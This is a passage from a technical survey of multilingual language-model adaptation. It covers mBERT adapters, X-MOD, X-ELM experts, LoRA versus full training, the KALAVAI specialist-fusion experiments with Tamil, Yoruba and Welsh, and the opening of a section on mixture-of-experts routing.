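*UNKs Everywhere* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) tested ways to adapt mBERT to unfamiliar scripts, since mBERT turns most text in such scripts into unknown-word tokens. The paper compared adapters that kept mBERT's tokeniser with adapters that came with a new tokeniser and new embeddings for the target language. Tokens that were also in mBERT's vocabulary, mostly single characters and pieces of Latin-script words, started with their mBERT embeddings.

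| Language (script) | mBERT | Adapters, old tokeniser | Adapters, new tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 0.9 | 10.7 | 46.5 |
| Tibetan (Tibetan) | 17.4 | 24.7 | 51.5 |
| Khmer (Khmer) | 10.7 | 18.1 | 61.0 |
| Divehi (Thaana) | 1.3 | 22.2 | 47.2 |
| Sinhala (Sinhala) | 2.5 | 18.7 | 56.3 |
| Average of four languages in Latin script | 39.1 | 56.6 | 48.8 |

These are F1 scores for finding names, averaged over four source languages. In the five unfamiliar scripts, giving the language its own weights raised the average by 12 points, and changing the tokeniser raised it by another 34. The new tokeniser made results worse in Māori, Ilokano, Guarani and Wolof, which use Latin letters. So extra weights can't make up for a tokeniser that handles a script badly, but replacing one that already works isn't worthwhile.

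The gap would probably be smaller in a model with byte fallback, which doesn't discard the characters. Finding names is also a favourable test, because Pfeiffer and colleagues found that many of the shared tokens were names in Latin letters. In a grammatical test on Amharic, the model with the new tokeniser linked 34.0% of words to the right word in the sentence, and adapters alone linked 14.0%. When the type of link also had to be right, the figures fell to 9.9% and 7.7%.

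### Modules present from the start

Adapters are added after the base model is trained, when competition between languages has already shaped its weights. In 2022, Pfeiffer and colleagues instead trained X-MOD, a model that has a module for each language from the start of training. In each layer, every sentence passes through the shared weights and its own language's module. The shared part has 270 million weights, and each module has 7 million. The comparison model had the same design but a single module for all languages, so both models did the same amount of computation per sentence.

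With 60 languages, X-MOD scored 62.8 at finding names in text, compared with 58.8 for the shared model, and 73.5% at sentence inference, compared with 72.5%. In finding names, Swahili gained the most over the shared model, rising from 57.2 to 73.4, while Tamil fell slightly, from 52.5 to 51.1. X-MOD also held its performance as the number of languages grew.

Adding modules afterwards did not have this effect. The researchers trained an ordinary model for 100,000 steps and then trained an adapter for each language for 25,000 more. The adapters' scores rose and fell with those of the shared model, so the curse affected them too. The researchers caution that other training schedules might work better.

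X-MOD could also learn new languages with its shared weights frozen. The researchers added seven, training a new module and new embeddings with a 30,000-token vocabulary for each. Two of the seven, Greek and Chinese, use scripts that none of the original 60 languages use. Greek still reached 76.2% in sentence inference, about the same as German (75.4%) and Bulgarian (77.4%). In a separate comparison across 16 languages, adding a language later worked as well as including it from the start.

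This is good evidence that a frozen network can handle a script it has hardly seen. But the modules also need text to train on, and Greek and Chinese have plenty. Training became less stable with the last 15 of the 75 languages, which included Kannada and Odia. The researchers suspect that the modules for these languages received too few updates because they had so little text.

### Cross-lingual expert language models

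Modules can also be complete models. In *branch-train-merge*, developers copy a partly trained model several times, train each copy on different text, and combine the copies' predictions. Despite the name, the copies themselves stay separate. Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) applied this method to languages in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* and called the result X-ELM.

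"Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models" describes training copies of XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion weights, as separate experts on text in 16 languages. The paper compares two ways of dividing the text among the experts. One groups documents by the words they contain, and the other groups languages by similarity of grammar and other features. Grouping by language worked better on average. In tests with 4, 8 and 16 experts, eight experts with two languages each did best.

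The baseline was a single "dense" copy of XGLM trained on all 16 languages with the same total budget of 21 billion tokens. Each of the eight experts trained on about 2.6 billion. Only one expert runs at a time, so answering takes no more computation than with the dense model, although the system has to store eight models. The perplexities in the table can be compared along each row, because all the models share a tokeniser, but not between languages.

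| Language | XGLM | Dense model | Language's expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 18.28 | 13.68 | 10.52 |
| Chinese | 17.91 | 13.12 | 11.24 |
| Turkish | 17.81 | 14.88 | 13.03 |
| Vietnamese | 13.07 | 11.09 | 9.69 |
| Urdu | 14.38 | 13.38 | 12.20 |
| Arabic | 16.85 | 14.97 | 14.16 |
| Swahili | 19.85 | 18.61 | 18.07 |
| English | 14.37 | 12.69 | 12.55 |
| Average of 16 languages | 14.74 | 12.68 | 11.77 |

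The experts beat the dense model in all 16 languages. Blevins and colleagues report an average advantage of 1.20, but they compared experts trained on 21 billion tokens with a dense model trained on 10.5 billion. When both are trained on the same number of tokens, the average advantage is 0.91.

Even with equal total budgets, the dense model and the experts can train on different amounts of text in each language. Vietnamese makes up 5% of the collection, so a dense model that samples text in proportion would train on about a billion tokens of it. The Vietnamese expert trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, nearly all Vietnamese, because it was paired with Swahili, which has very little text. Much of the gain in Vietnamese could come from this extra text. English gives a better test of whether reduced competition between languages helps, because the dense model trained on at least as much English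 as the expert did. The English expert was still better by 0.14, so reduced competition seems to help, but perhaps not by much.

Experts trained on a single language did worse than experts trained on pairs in nearly every case. With 10.5 billion tokens, average perplexity was 12.94 for the sixteen single-language experts, 12.19 for the eight paired experts, and 12.97 for the dense model. Related languages evidently help each other. Swahili was the main exception, and its perplexity fell from 18.3 to 16.4 when it had its own expert. Blevins and colleagues suggest that Vietnamese, its partner in the pair, was too distant to help. Swahili's small share of the pair's text, about 1%, is another likely reason.

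#### Adding languages to the set

To add a language, the researchers copied the expert for a similar language and trained the copy on both languages. The Azerbaijani expert started from the Turkish one, Hebrew from Arabic, Polish from Russian and Swedish from English. For comparison, they trained the dense model further on all eight languages together.

| New language | XGLM | Dense model, further trained | New expert |
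|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani | 1,467 | 65.7 | 32.7 |
| Hebrew | 1,817 | 53.1 | 26.2 |
| Polish | 212 | 17.7 | 16.6 |
| Swedish | 105 | 27.4 | 26.2 |

The older experts did not change, so the set lost none of its earlier ability. The dense model's perplexity rose by an average of 1.91 in the languages left out of the further training. Hebrew is the only one of the four languages with an alphabet that none of the original 16 use, and performance in Hebrew improved greatly without a new tokeniser.

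The amount of training text again affects the comparison. If the four new experts split the dense model's training budget equally, and all the models sampled text in proportion to the collection, the Azerbaijani and Hebrew experts were trained on two to three times as much text in their languages as the dense model was, and the Polish and Swedish experts on less. The Polish and Swedish experts had a much smaller advantage, but it is better evidence for separate experts because, under these assumptions, extra text cannot explain it.

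#### Tasks and wrong choices

The gains in perplexity hardly carried over to tasks. Without worked examples, the language experts scored 44.2% in sentence inference, compared with 44.3% for the dense model and 44.9% for the original XGLM. On choosing the right ending for a story, the experts and XGLM both scored 57.8%, and the dense model scored 56.1%. All the models scored close to chance (50%) at recognising paraphrases. Hindi had the largest gain in perplexity, but its expert scored below XGLM in both sentence inference and story endings. Blevins and colleagues conclude that the gains transfer to tasks, which overstates these results. Small models may be too weak at these tasks to show a difference.

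Each expert also got worse at languages outside its own pair. Perplexity was higher than XGLM's in 84% of those cases, by 3.1 on average. Across all the sets of experts, 95% of experts got worse at Urdu but only 25% got worse at English, so choosing the wrong expert would do the most harm in the languages with the least text.

When the language is unknown, the system can combine the predictions of several experts:

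$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_e \alpha_e\, p_e(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \alpha_e \propto \exp\!\left(-d_e^2/T\right)$$

Here $d_e$ is the distance between the words so far and the typical text in expert $e$'s training data, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest expert. The weights change as the text goes on, so the method could in principle handle mixed-language text. The researchers used it with the eight experts trained on grouped documents, and running only the best two gave almost the same perplexity as running all eight.

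### Adapters compared with full training

Most recent adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $A$ and $B$ together have about 66,000 weights, compared with nearly 17 million in $W_0$.

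Such a small update may limit how much a model can learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of Llama 2 7B in which LoRA learned less than full training during continued pretraining, even at rank 256. That study trained on programming and mathematics, but the developers of *LLiMba* (2026), a model for Sardinian, cite it as their reason for training every weight on raw text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that an adapter learned little of their five target languages.

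Owodunni and Kumar (2025) found otherwise in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili, Urdu or Galician, without replaying any older text. They compared full training, LoRA in every layer, and LoRA in only the first ten and last two layers. The third method also trained the embeddings and output weights, but left the middle layers unchanged because they seem to do much of their processing in English. The table shows accuracy in sentence inference, where guessing gives 33%.

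| | Swahili, after Swahili training | Hindi, after Swahili training | Urdu, after Urdu training | Hindi, after Urdu training | English, after Urdu training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% | 49.0% | 36.4% | 49.0% | 54.9% |
| All weights | 45.5% | 34.2% | 39.7% | 35.8% | 49.9% |
| LoRA, every layer | 47.7% | 45.3% | 42.7% | 39.1% | 55.8% |
| LoRA, selected layers | 45.3% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 57.1% |

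Full training on Swahili reduced Hindi accuracy almost to chance. LoRA preserved Hindi much better and improved Swahili and Urdu at least as much on this test. The settings for full training may have been too aggressive, since full training would normally be expected to produce larger gains. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026), a paper on bringing a model's representations of different languages closer together, reports a similar advantage for LoRA in Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 53.6 against 36.9 for full training.

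Models scored lower in other languages while the adapter was on, even though the base model's weights were frozen. The Hindi score fell by ten points after LoRA training on Urdu, although the two languages are closely related. On a commonsense reasoning test, LoRA training on Swahili lowered the Spanish score from 81.4% to 70.6%.

Urdu gained less than Swahili with every method. Owodunni and Kumar attribute this to Llama's tokeniser, which splits Urdu's Perso-Arabic script into small pieces. They report that Qwen 2.5, which supports Arabic, forgot less when trained on Urdu than on Swahili, and conclude that a language can be added successfully if the model already represents its script. This fits the results on mBERT, but the study tested only one language with a poorly covered script, and Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways.

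Another experiment averaged a model trained on Swahili with one trained on Galician. On sentence inference, the averaged model improved in Swahili nearly as much as a single model trained on both languages. On choosing story endings, its Swahili score rose only from 55.9% to 56.5%, while the jointly trained model reached 62.1%. Averaging is therefore an unreliable way to combine separately trained models.

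The largest comparison gives less encouraging results. In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B with text in 96 or 200 languages. For each set of languages, they tested two plain LoRA configurations and five that used several small adapters with a rule for combining or choosing among them. All the languages shared the adapters in every configuration.

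All 14 trained systems scored lower than the original model on the Belebele reading comprehension test, typically by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Thirteen of them predicted FLORES sentences better, but reduced bits per byte by only 0.4% to 1.4%. Topic classification scores rose in some cases and fell in others. The more complicated adapters had no consistent advantage over plain LoRA. In the comparison with systems trained on 200 languages, the original model ranked third of eight overall.

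The languages that Llama handled worst gained the most or lost the least. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that training on raw text improves prediction but weakens the ability to answer questions about a passage, though they did not test this. The training mixture also kept the languages in their natural proportions, so the smallest ones had little text to learn from. Because the base model stayed frozen, a developer could switch on an adapter only where it helps, but would need to test it in each language to find out where it does.

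It may be better not to train at all. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared several kinds of adaptation on three base models, five lower-resource languages and seven tasks. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, or translating the input into English first, tended to work far better than every method that changed the weights. Translation needs a system that already handles the language, and worked examples take up many tokens in a badly encoded script. Still, both avoid the expense of training, so any specialist model should have to outperform them.

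## An experiment with Tamil, Yoruba and Welsh specialists

Separately trained specialists are useful only if each text reaches the right one. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained a small router to direct the texts and tested it on specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and computer code. Tamil has its own script, Welsh uses almost plain English letters, and Yoruba uses English letters with added marks. Every specialist kept the original tokeniser, so any improvement had to come from training rather than from a better encoding.

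### Training and joining the specialists

Kumaresan started with Pythia-410M, a model with about 410 million weights that the research group EleutherAI trained mostly on English. EleutherAI released saved copies, called checkpoints, from many points in the training, and Kumaresan used the one from step 10,000 of 143,000, only 7% of the way through. Kumaresan then trained four copies of this checkpoint separately for 2,000 steps each, with no weights frozen: one each on Tamil, Welsh and Yoruba Wikipedia, and one on Python code. The Tamil collection had 208,000 chunks of text, the Welsh one 37,500 and the Yoruba one 13,700.

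To join the specialists, all four read the same text side by side. At token $t$, specialist $i$ produces a last hidden state $h_t^{(i)}$ and a vector of scores for the possible next tokens, the logits $z_t^{(i)}$. The router averages the hidden states, turns the average into one weight per specialist, and uses those weights to mix the logits:

$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_t^{(i)}, \qquad g_t = \text{softmax}(W\bar h_t), \qquad z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{t,i}\, z_t^{(i)}$$

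The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A second softmax, applied to $z_t$, gives the probabilities of the next token. This stage trained only $W$, which has 4,096 weights (four specialists times hidden states of 1,024 numbers). Training ran for 500 steps on a mixture of all four kinds of text, using the ordinary next-token loss and no language labels.

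X-ELM mixed its experts' probabilities, whereas this method mixes logits, which amounts to multiplying the specialists' probabilities together:

$$p(x) \propto \prod_{i} p_i(x)^{g_i}$$

When the specialists' probabilities are averaged, a high probability from one specialist can be enough to make a token likely, but when they are multiplied, a specialist with a substantial weight can rule out a token by giving it almost no probability. This difference hardly mattered in the successful language runs, because the router gave each language's own specialist more than 99.98% of the weight, so the output was practically that specialist's alone.

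The copies should start from the same checkpoint. When Kumaresan started three specialists in English-language subjects from different checkpoints, at steps 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, the router gave the code specialist 11% of the weight on fiction, up from almost none. But the fused model's improvement over the original fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%.

### Results in the two successful runs

The experiment ran with three random seeds, and the table gives results only for the two runs in which the router worked. The table's last two columns show loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

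| Text | Original model, perplexity | Own specialist | Fused model | Loss per token, before and after | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.44 → 1.10 | 23% |
| Yoruba | 41.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 3.74 → 2.04 | 45% |
| Welsh | 102.7 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 4.63 → 3.10 | 33% |
| Python code | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 2.10 → 2.09 | under 1% |

Kumaresan describes the Yoruba result as a 5.4-fold improvement, which is the ratio of the perplexities before and after training. The 45% fall in loss is a better way to report the same change because it is the same in every unit. The tokeniser splits the test text into the same tokens before and after training, so converting to bits per byte or bits per sentence multiplies both losses by the same factor. A perplexity ratio depends on the size of the tokens. Tamil's perplexity improved by a factor of 1.4 per token, but if every Tamil character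 takes three tokens, that is a factor of 2.7 per character.

The fused model matched each specialist but beat none of them, so its contribution was to pick the right one. The study's headline gain of 21.76% compares the fused model with the best single specialist, averaged over all four kinds of text. That is a weak baseline because the Yoruba specialist, for example, is also scored on Tamil and Welsh. The fused model's average loss was about 30% lower than the original model's. Yoruba and Welsh account for about 90% of that reduction, partly because Tamil's loss per token was already small.

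These are large improvements for 2,000 steps of training, and the Tamil result helps separate the two possible causes of poor performance. The Tamil specialist received text in exactly the same fragments as the original model, yet the loss fell by 23%. A good part of the original model's weakness in Tamil must therefore have come from a lack of training. No specialist received a new vocabulary, so it is unknown how much a better encoding would have added.

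Each specialist's test text came from the same source as its training text. Small Wikipedias often contain many short articles built from one template, and a model can learn to predict these without learning much of the language. Some of the gain in Yoruba and Welsh may come from learning such templates.

### Why Tamil looked easy

Going by perplexity, the original model was better at Tamil (4.2) than at Python (8.2) or Welsh (102.7). That ranking cannot be right, because the model was trained on plenty of code and hardly any Tamil.

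The Tamil block of Unicode contains 72 characters. By the arithmetic of the Kannada example, a model that gave each one equal probability would have a perplexity of about 4.2 (the cube root of 72) if each character took three tokens. The original Pythia also scored 4.2, though the exact match is partly luck, because real text also contains spaces and punctuation. Pythia's vocabulary may also join some of the bytes, in which case the model had learned somewhat more than the alphabet. At three tokens per character, the original's score corresponds to an even choice among about 74 characters, and the specialist's 3.0 to a choice among 27.

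Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) explain in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that GPT-2's splitting pattern, like GPT-4's, breaks words at vowel signs and other combining marks, so a word needs at least as many tokens as it has pieces. They calculate that Tamil therefore needs at least 6.76 tokens per word on average, whatever text the tokeniser is trained on.

They did not test Pythia's tokeniser. If it uses the same pattern, as most byte-level tokenisers do, the original model's loss was at least 6.76 × 1.44, or 9.7, per Tamil word. That is a perplexity of about 16,000 per word, compared with about 1,700 for the specialist. Both figures are rough, because the floor comes from FLORES sentences and the losses from Wikipedia, but they are much more believable for a model that had barely seen Tamil.

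A specialist that keeps this tokeniser cannot get below the floor. When Regmi and colleagues raised Nepali's share of a tokeniser's training text from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. With a pattern that accepts vowel signs, the number changed by 33.9%.

The researchers also trained three models with 268 million weights to measure the effect of the cuts. With equal compute, the corrected pattern lowered bits per byte in Nepali by 4.4%. When a model with the faulty pattern was given 59% more compute, enough to train on the same amount of text as the corrected one, the difference shrank to 0.65%, which is too small to trust from a single seed. In this experiment, the faulty encoding therefore hurt mainly by reducing how much text the model could train on with a fixed number of tokens.

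### The run that failed

With the third seed, the router gave the Tamil specialist 99.84% of the weight on Yoruba text. The Yoruba specialist had trained as well as in the other runs, but the fused model hardly used it, and Yoruba's perplexity stayed at 41.5. The gain over the best specialist was 6.14%. Over all three seeds, the mean gain was 16.55%, with a standard deviation of 9.02 percentage points.

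Kumaresan reports the failure in the body of the study, but the abstract and the code repository give only the 21.76% from the two successes. The three-seed mean is a fairer headline figure, but three runs are too few to show how often routing fails. One failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

Because the accidental misrouting put almost all the weight on the Tamil specialist, 41.5 is roughly that specialist's own perplexity on Yoruba. The original model's was 41.9, so training on Tamil had neither helped nor harmed Yoruba. Misrouting therefore removed Yoruba's whole improvement but did not make the result worse than the original model's, unlike in X-ELM, where most experts became worse at other languages.

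#### Whether the encoding explains it

Kumaresan attributes the confusion to the tokeniser, describing Tamil and Yoruba as "byte-fallback scripts" whose hidden states were too similar for the router to separate. That label is wrong because Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet and Pythia's tokeniser is byte-level BPE, which has no byte fallback.

The shared-encoding explanation has some merit. Unicode has no single code point for an ọ with a tone accent, so the accent is a separate combining mark, and GPT-2's pattern would split a Yoruba word there just as it splits a Tamil word at a vowel sign. But most letters in a Yoruba sentence are ordinary ones, and the perplexities of 41.9 and 4.2 suggest that the model received very different kinds of token for the two languages. If a shared encoding caused the confusion, Yoruba would have been at least as likely to be confused with Welsh as with Tamil.

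A larger experiment with twenty specialists gives further reason to doubt the tokeniser explanation. It included Tamil and Yoruba, as well as Hindi and Thai, which should be easier to confuse with Tamil because their characters begin with the same byte. In all three seeds, the router gave each language's own specialist more than 99% of the weight. However, this experiment used a larger model and trained the router for twice as many steps, so it does not rule out the tokeniser as a contributing cause in the smaller experiment.

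The way the router learns offers another explanation, which the study did not test. Let $a_i$ be the router's score for specialist $i$ before the softmax, $p$ the mixed probabilities, and $y$ a vector with 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = g_i\,(p-y)\cdot\left(z^{(i)}-z\right)$$

Because of the factor $g_i$, a specialist with almost no weight also gets almost no gradient to raise it, however good its predictions are. If the random starting values favoured the Tamil specialist on Yoruba text, the router could have settled on it before the Yoruba specialist's weight had time to grow. Optimisers such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients, but 500 steps leave little time for that. This would explain why the outcome depended on the seed.

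Whatever the cause, a developer can detect the failure by comparing the fused model with each specialist on just a few held-out passages. The difference in Yoruba, 41.5 against 7.7, would have been obvious.

### Twenty specialists and two that did harm

The larger experiment used Pythia-1B, again from step 10,000, with ten language specialists and ten subject specialists. Each specialist trained for 2,000 steps and the router for 1,000. The table gives the fused model's fall in loss relative to the original model, averaged over three seeds. A negative figure means the loss rose.

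| Language | Fall in loss | Subject | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 58.4% | Law | 36.5% |
| Swahili | 38.3% | Mathematics | 22.5% |
| Welsh | 37.2% | Medicine | 14.4% |
| Tamil | 25.3% | Chemistry | 13.1% |
| Thai | 19.2% | Finance | 12.5% |
| Hindi | 18.0% | Patents | 8.4% |
| Indonesian | 12.5% | Fiction | 8.3% |
| Vietnamese | 12.3% | Code | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 11.2% | Instructions | −12.5% |
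| Spanish | 5.2% | Dialogue | −23.8% |

All ten languages improved, and the gains were generally largest in those the original model had probably seen least. The gain over the best single specialist was 16.71%, varying by only 0.07 points between seeds. These languages were fairly easy to route, though, because no two of them share a non-Latin script. The router was less able to separate two overlapping subjects, medicine and chemistry. On chemistry text, it gave the medical specialist 53% of the weight and the chemistry specialist 47%. Both subjects still improved, so dividing the weight between similar specialists need not do much harm.

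Dialogue and instructions got worse because their specialists had far too little text, 184 and 283 chunks respectively. Over 2,000 steps, even at one chunk per step, the dialogue specialist must have gone through its entire collection at least ten times. It presumably memorised those passages and became worse at predicting new ones. The routing correctly matched dialogue to the dialogue specialist, giving it 97.1% of the weight, but that specialist was the wrong model to use.

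#### Keeping the original model in the pool

One safeguard is to add an untouched copy of Pythia as a twenty-first member. If the router gave that copy all the weight on dialogue, the output would be identical to the original model's.

But the router would have to choose the untouched model, and its behaviour suggests that it might not. The pool already contained better models for dialogue than the dialogue specialist. In tests with Pythia-410M, specialists in English subjects were at most about 4% worse than the original model on one another's text, whereas the dialogue specialist was around 24% worse on its own subject. The fiction specialist would probably have handled dialogue better, but the router ignored it. One likely reason is that the router learned from the same few passages that the dialogue specialist had memorised. On those passages, the dialogue specialist would outperform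 an untouched model too. The safeguard should work if the router trains on text that no specialist has seen.

The closest experiment kept only part of the original model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended a 7-billion-weight chat model by adding experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Their design builds on *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024), which places the specialists' feed-forward networks side by side in each layer as experts and averages the rest of their weights. Morrison and colleagues also kept the original model's feed-forward networks as a fifth, frozen expert.

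| Average score | Original model | All five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 |

The frozen expert did not protect chat. This result does not directly test the safeguard, because training changed some of the weights the experts share, including attention. The pool therefore no longer contained the original model intact, as it would with an untouched copy of Pythia.

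The specialists' training data had a larger effect. A mathematics expert trained only on mathematical instructions scored 15.7 in chat, while one also trained on general instructions scored 40.9, although both were paired with the frozen expert. A language community with only a few hundred passages would probably do better to mix in other text, or to leave its specialist out until the specialist beats the original model on unseen passages.

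### Predicting the gain

The broadest claim in the study is that developers can predict whether fusion is worthwhile before they attempt it. From six experiments, Kumaresan fitted a line:

$$\text{gain} = 0.82 \times \text{divergence} - 2.72$$

Gain and divergence are both percentages, and gain is measured against the best single specialist. The fitted line reaches zero gain at a divergence of about 3.3%. The fit is fairly good ($R^2$ = 0.86), but with six points the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.35 to 1.28.

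"Divergence" here means the average percentage by which the specialists reduced the loss on their own text, not a distance between models. Much of its relation to the fused model's gain therefore follows from arithmetic. If the router always picks the right specialist, the fused model gets every specialist's improvement, so its gain must grow with the average improvement.

The number of specialists matters as well. Suppose there are $N$ of them, all subjects start with the same loss, and each specialist reduces the loss on its own subject by a fraction $D$ without changing the others. The best single specialist then improves the overall average by only $D/N$, and the gain over it is

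$$\frac{D\,(1-1/N)}{1-D/N}$$

With $D$ at 15.7%, this gives 11% for three specialists and 15% for twenty. The fitted line predicted a gain of 10.1% for the twenty-specialist run, but the actual gain was 16.7%. Kumaresan attributes the excess to the mix of languages and subjects, but most of it follows from having twenty specialists, none of which performs well on average across all twenty tests.

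The study also concludes that gains on low-resource languages will probably exceed the prediction. The line predicts a gain of 18.2% for the four-way language run, and the two successful seeds gained 21.8%. The mean gain across all seeds, including the failed one, is 16.6%, which is below the prediction.

The useful part of the rule is its initial measurement, which compares each specialist with the original model on held-out text. This takes minutes and would have flagged the dialogue and instruction specialists before anyone trained a router.

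#### Low-rank adapters

Training every weight of every specialist is expensive, so Kumaresan also tried LoRA adapters. The specialists covered code, science and fiction.

| Training method | Average fall in loss on own subject | Fused model against best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | −1.5% | +0.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | −5.6% | −2.7% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | −12.1% | −7.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | −20.3% | −13.9% |
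| Most weights trained | +15.7% | +7.7% |

The adapters made the specialists worse than the original model at the subjects they trained on. The study attributes this to overfitting, which is hard to believe because training most of the weights worked well, even though it gives a model far more room to overfit. Unsuitable settings seem more likely, since raising the learning rate made the rank-64 result even worse. Owodunni and Kumar's adapters improved Llama's Swahili and Urdu, so this table is weak evidence against using adapters as language specialists.

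### Separate specialists or one model trained on everything

Judging whether separate training was worthwhile requires a comparison with a single model trained on all the data together for the same total number of steps. A comparison with the best specialist is not enough. Kumaresan ran the single-model comparison for English subjects and for professional subjects.

| Subjects and model | Fused specialists, average loss | One model on mixed data |
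|---|---|---|
| Code, science and fiction, Pythia-410M | 2.218 | 2.229 |
| Code, science and fiction, Pythia-1B | 2.090 | 2.097 |
| Medicine, law and patents, Pythia-410M | 2.418 | 2.462 |

The fused models were 0.3% to 1.8% better, but they needed about three times as much computing to run. On fiction, the mixed 410M model was clearly better than the specialist (a loss of 2.08 against 2.22). A single larger model, Pythia-1.4B, also beat the fused 410M model on the English subjects, with a loss of 2.143. The main argument for separate specialists is therefore that hospitals or language communities unable to share their text can still combine the models they train on it.

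Neither the four-way run nor the twenty-specialist one includes such a baseline for the languages, and the appendices list none. The large gains in Yoruba and Welsh show that further training works, but one copy of Pythia trained on all four collections might have done nearly as well. Languages could also interfere with one another more than English subjects do. That would favour specialists, and X-ELM did keep a small advantage when training budgets were equal.

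### The cost of running every specialist

The fused model runs all its specialists on every token. With three of them, it took 2.9 times as long as the original at 410 million weights and 3.4 times as long at 1 billion, and memory use also roughly tripled. Running twenty specialists would take about twenty times as much computation as running one model.

The router puts nearly all its weight on one specialist, so running only that one would save computation, but it increased the loss in Kumaresan's tests. With Pythia-410M, the loss rose from 2.57 to 3.11, worse than the original model's 2.69, even though the router picked the same specialist every time. With Pythia-1B, the loss rose only from 2.38 to 2.41, but the router's choice matched its earlier one on just 10% of tokens. Morrison and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an overall score of 49.1 when all five of their experts ran,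 48.2 with four and 31.1 with one.

The study offers two reasons for its result. The router normally reads the average of all the specialists' hidden states, and that average changes when only one of them runs. The other specialists might also contribute through their share of the weight. Neither reason explains the 410M result well, because the choice of specialist did not change there and the others' share was under 0.3%.

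Another test in the same study contradicts it. When each subject's text went only to its own specialist and no other model ran, the loss was 2.218, identical to the full fused model's. The project's code repository still describes sending text to a single specialist as catastrophic, with a result 21.1% worse than the best specialist, and its web page, *KALAVAI / Cooperative Specialist Fusion*, also says that this fails. Those statements may predate a correction to the evaluation. The earlier version tested the fused model and the specialists on different stretches of text, and it put the main English gain at 14.2% instead of 7.7%.

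The 2.218 figure is much easier to believe, because the fused model's losses match the individual specialists' to four decimal places. For text in a single known language, that language's specialist alone should give the same quality, with only one model to load and run. A user would need the full set only when the language is unknown or changes within the text, and the four-way run did not test mixed-language text.

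### Untested abilities

The language results measure only loss. The fused model was not tested on tasks such as answering questions in Yoruba or translating from Welsh. On five English tests, the fused 1B model for English subjects averaged 49.6%, against 50.6% for the original, and the fused 6.9B model averaged 52.2%, against 51.6% for the original. With 500 questions per test, these differences could easily be noise.

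The four-way run also left out ordinary English prose, so it cannot show whether the fused model kept its ability in English, Pythia's strongest language. Its pool contained neither an English specialist nor the original model. The published averages suggest some forgetting. The 21.76% gain implies that the best single specialist had an average loss of about 2.66 over the four kinds of text. If that was the Yoruba specialist, its losses on the other three had risen by about 0.43 in total, and if it was the Welsh one, by about 0.27. The fused model would have to send English sentences to one of these altered copies or to the code specialist.

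The early checkpoint may also exaggerate the method's benefit. On English subjects, the gain over the best specialist with Pythia-1B was 8.75% at step 5,000 but only 0.40% after full training, because the specialists had little left to add. The gain remained larger in the fully trained 410M and 6.9B models, at 7.5% and 5.2%, so the decline does not simply follow size. A fully trained Pythia has still seen very little Yoruba or Tamil, so specialists in those languages would probably keep more of their advantage than specialists in English fiction. But every language result comes from a model that had completed 7% of its training, and further training might have taught it some of what the specialists added.

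## Routing between languages in mixture-of-experts models

KALAVAI's router mixed the outputs of specialists that were complete language models, whereas the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are parts of a single model. Each layer has one attention block, which processes every token, followed by several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of the usual one. A small router in each layer picks a few experts for each token. Many of the largest recent models use this design because adding experts lets a model store more without adding much computation per token.

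### How a router chooses experts

Let $x$ be a token's hidden state when it reaches the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer then runs only the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities, the set $T$, and adds up their outputs:

$$p = \text{softmax}(xW_r), \qquad y = x + \sum_{i\in T}\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in T}p_j}\,E_i(x)$$

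OLMoE, an open model trained mostly on English, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. Each layer runs eight of its experts per token, so the model uses about one billion of its seven billion weights at a time.

The router is trained without language labels, using the ordinary next-token loss and usually an added penalty proportional to $N\sum_i f_iP_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. The penalty discourages the router from leaving experts idle, as KALAVAI's router left its Yoruba specialist in the failed run.

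Choosing an expert differs from choosing a whole model because no expert can produce text by itself. The router also chooses again at every layer, so a Kannada token can share experts with English tokens at one layer and use different ones at the next.

### Which experts different languages use

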